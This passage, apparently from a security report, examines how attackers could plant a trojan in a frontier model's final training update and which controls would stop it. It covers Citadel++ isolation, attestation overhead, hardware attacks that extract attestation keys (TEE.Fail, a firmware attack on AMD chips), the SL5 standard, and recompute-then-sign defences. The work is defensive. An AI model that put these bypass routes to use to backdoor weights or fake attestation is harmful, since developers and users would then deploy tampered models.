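The third step requires extra work because an attestation report for a whole virtual machine typically covers only its firmware, the first program it loads. An attacker could leave the firmware alone and replace the operating system. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues put hashes of the operating system's core files into the firmware, which checks those files as the machine starts. More hashes cover the rest of the system software. The team also disables remote login, so nobody can change the machine after the key service has checked it.

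These checks cover only Citadel++'s own open-source software. Nobody inspects the company's training code, because the company wants to keep it secret. If that code contains a malicious library, the checks won't catch it, and Citadel++ will run it inside the protected environment.

Chen and colleagues' system, Citadel++, defends against training code that tries to leak the hospitals' data. It runs the data-handling code in a fresh process for every step, with a clean set of files and no network access. The code can return only gradients. Citadel++ clips these and adds random noise before passing them on.

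Citadel++'s design would also restrict an attacker who wants to tamper with the final update. Malicious data-handling code can only submit a false gradient, which Citadel++ then clips, and it can't store a count of the steps to identify the last one. Malicious model-updating code is much more dangerous because it can choose the new weights directly.

A developer could use this separation and reduce the model-updating part to a short optimiser that several people have read. Most dependencies would then be unable to write to the weights. The developer would probably leave out the random noise, which protects privacy but can make a large model much less accurate. Chen and colleagues didn't test the design against trojans, so this use of it is an inference.

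The separation slowed a very small network by 44.3%, a small image classifier by 8.8%, and RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model, by 3.6%. The percentage slowdown falls because larger models spend more of each step computing gradients. Frontier models are far larger than RoBERTa-base, but they also run across thousands of processors, a setup Chen and colleagues didn't test.

The hardware protection slows computation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with the protection on and off. A language model answering prompts lost about 1% to 3% of its speed with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in showing a small slowdown.

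Those figures are for using a model, and training could slow down more. Asad and Grunseid trace the slowdown to a fixed delay for each operation that involves the main processor, and to the encryption of traffic between graphics processors. Larger batches spread the fixed delay over more work. The slowdown from encryption depends on how much of each step the graphics processors spend exchanging data, which they do constantly in a large training run. If the exchange takes up 20% of each step and encryption makes it take 50% longer, the whole step takes 10% longer.

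### Attacks on the hardware

A customer who relies on attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists four assumptions for AMD's system: AMD's chips contain no backdoor, its root keys are secret, the firmware of its security processor has no exploitable flaws, and it issues authentic certificates.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that breaks the firmware assumption on at least one generation of processors, AMD's EPYC Milan. The attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with that secret could presumably forge attestation reports for software that the machine isn't running.

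Another attack, TEE.Fail, published in October 2025, requires physical access to a server and reads the traffic between its processor and memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it could extract attestation keys even from some fully updated machines with Intel processors. An attacker can then run AI workloads outside the protected environment while passing NVIDIA's checks. In training, that would let the attacker change the last update while the customer receives a valid attestation report.

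*Proof of Cloud* (2025) reports that the equipment for attacks of this kind can cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD both exclude these attacks from what their products are meant to withstand. AMD has added a start-up check against one related attack, but not a general defence.

An attestation report also doesn't show where a machine is, so a genuine chip in an attacker's workshop can look the same as one in a guarded data centre. *Proof of Cloud* proposes matching the report with a second one signed by the cloud provider, which would confirm that the machine is in the provider's data centre. This helps against outsiders, but it wouldn't stop an employee of the provider who can open the server.

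Main processors and graphics processors also need separate checks. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large generative models, requires the virtual machine to get a report from the graphics processor before trusting that processor. A customer who checks only the main processor therefore knows little about the chip that does most of the training.

Attestation is still worth having on rented machines because it makes tampering much harder for a cloud employee who can only log in remotely. However, it is not a reliable defence against a state with physical access to the servers.

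### What standards ask for

The most demanding proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The March 2026 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and changes to chips.

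The draft puts the most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves", systems with no connection to outside networks. Only code that has passed testing and carries an approved signature may run there, and two authorised people must approve critical operations on the weights. Engineers can't write code interactively inside an enclave, which would remove notebooks and code loaded during a run as routes to the final update. AI agents can run unreviewed experiments, but only outside the enclaves.

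Many of the measures are mainly designed to prevent theft. For example, a physical limit on outgoing data makes it hard to copy the weights out of an enclave. This also hinders a final-update attacker, who may need a recent checkpoint to prepare a trojan that fits the model. But it doesn't stop a malicious library that has passed testing and computes the change to the weights inside the enclave.

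For encrypted connections between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues require two devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't break the protection by itself. They don't require two independent versions of the training software, although the same reasoning would apply. They say developers should build their own versions of critical components when the supply-chain risk is unacceptable. The optimiser would be a good candidate because its code is short.

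Some of the draft's hardware requirements go beyond current products. The AI chip must isolate its own memory and check the signature of every program it runs, even if the main processor is compromised. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, these protections depend on the main processor's trusted execution environment, which attacks such as TEE.Fail can undermine.

Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, make less demanding proposals. They want developers to check regularly that the models they are running match stored hashes. Before a release, they want more than one person to approve it and someone independent to confirm that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. None of these checks would catch a trojan already in the authorised checkpoint.

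Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that weights are harder to protect during training, because they change at every step and so have no fixed hash to compare against. They suggest recording the weights, gradients, optimiser state, data and settings at each step, but expect this to take too much storage. Recording only the end of the run would be much more practical. For a model with 100 billion weights, adding the gradient to a checkpoint increases its size from 1.2 to 1.6 terabytes, so the last 100 steps would need about 160 terabytes.

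Other guidance is more general. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) calls for tracking provenance from data collection to deployment. NIST (2026) is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, but the outline it released in January covers organisations that use predictive AI for tasks such as maintenance, not the training of frontier models.

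### What developers say they do

Of these sources, Google's account is the most specific about a developer's own practice. Google reported that review by several people and protected builds already applied to production software across the company. Signing the provenance of models was still in progress in April 2024 and may be complete by now. Chaudhuri and colleagues said that the stricter SLSA levels were hard to reach because training takes a long time, needs a lot of computing power and is difficult to isolate. Google was exploring whether its existing data-access logs could fill gaps in the records.

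Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's chief information security officer, for contributing to the SL5 draft, but say that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. Employees of Microsoft and Cohere helped lead the group behind the Coalition for Secure AI's signing framework. This involvement shows that developers take the subject seriously, but it is weak evidence that they have adopted the controls. Outsiders can't verify Google's description either.

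Concern about slowing down research may explain some of the delay. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of their measures would slow it enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Bans on interactive coding and on changes during a run would probably be especially unpopular with researchers.

### Which controls would close the route?

Four controls would together close most of the final-update route:

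1. **Restrict and review the code that can write to the weights.** At least two people approve it, and nobody changes it during the run. This assumes that the reviewers can recognise malicious code, which is realistic only if there isn't much of it. Separating the optimiser from the other software would help.
2. **Save a checkpoint before the last steps in write-once storage.** This assumes that the checkpoint is genuine and that the attacker didn't insert the trojan earlier.
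3. **Recompute the steps after that checkpoint with independent software.** This assumes that the attacker hasn't compromised both versions, and that the differences caused by rounding are too small to hide a trojan.
4. **Sign the weights only after the recomputed result matches, and deploy only signed weights.** This assumes that the attacker can't reach the signing key and that no executive can override the rule.

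If the signing service waits for the independent result before signing, the signature also shows that two separate systems got the same result for the last steps.

A developer that rents its machines should add hardware attestation, which assumes that nobody with physical access is attacking the machines. Attestation matters most on the machines that do the recomputing, which should ideally belong to a different provider from the one that ran the training.

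A developer that can afford only one new control should probably start by recomputing the last training steps with independent software. This can expose a malicious library that every reviewer has missed. The software is the expensive part, but the developer can reuse it for later models.
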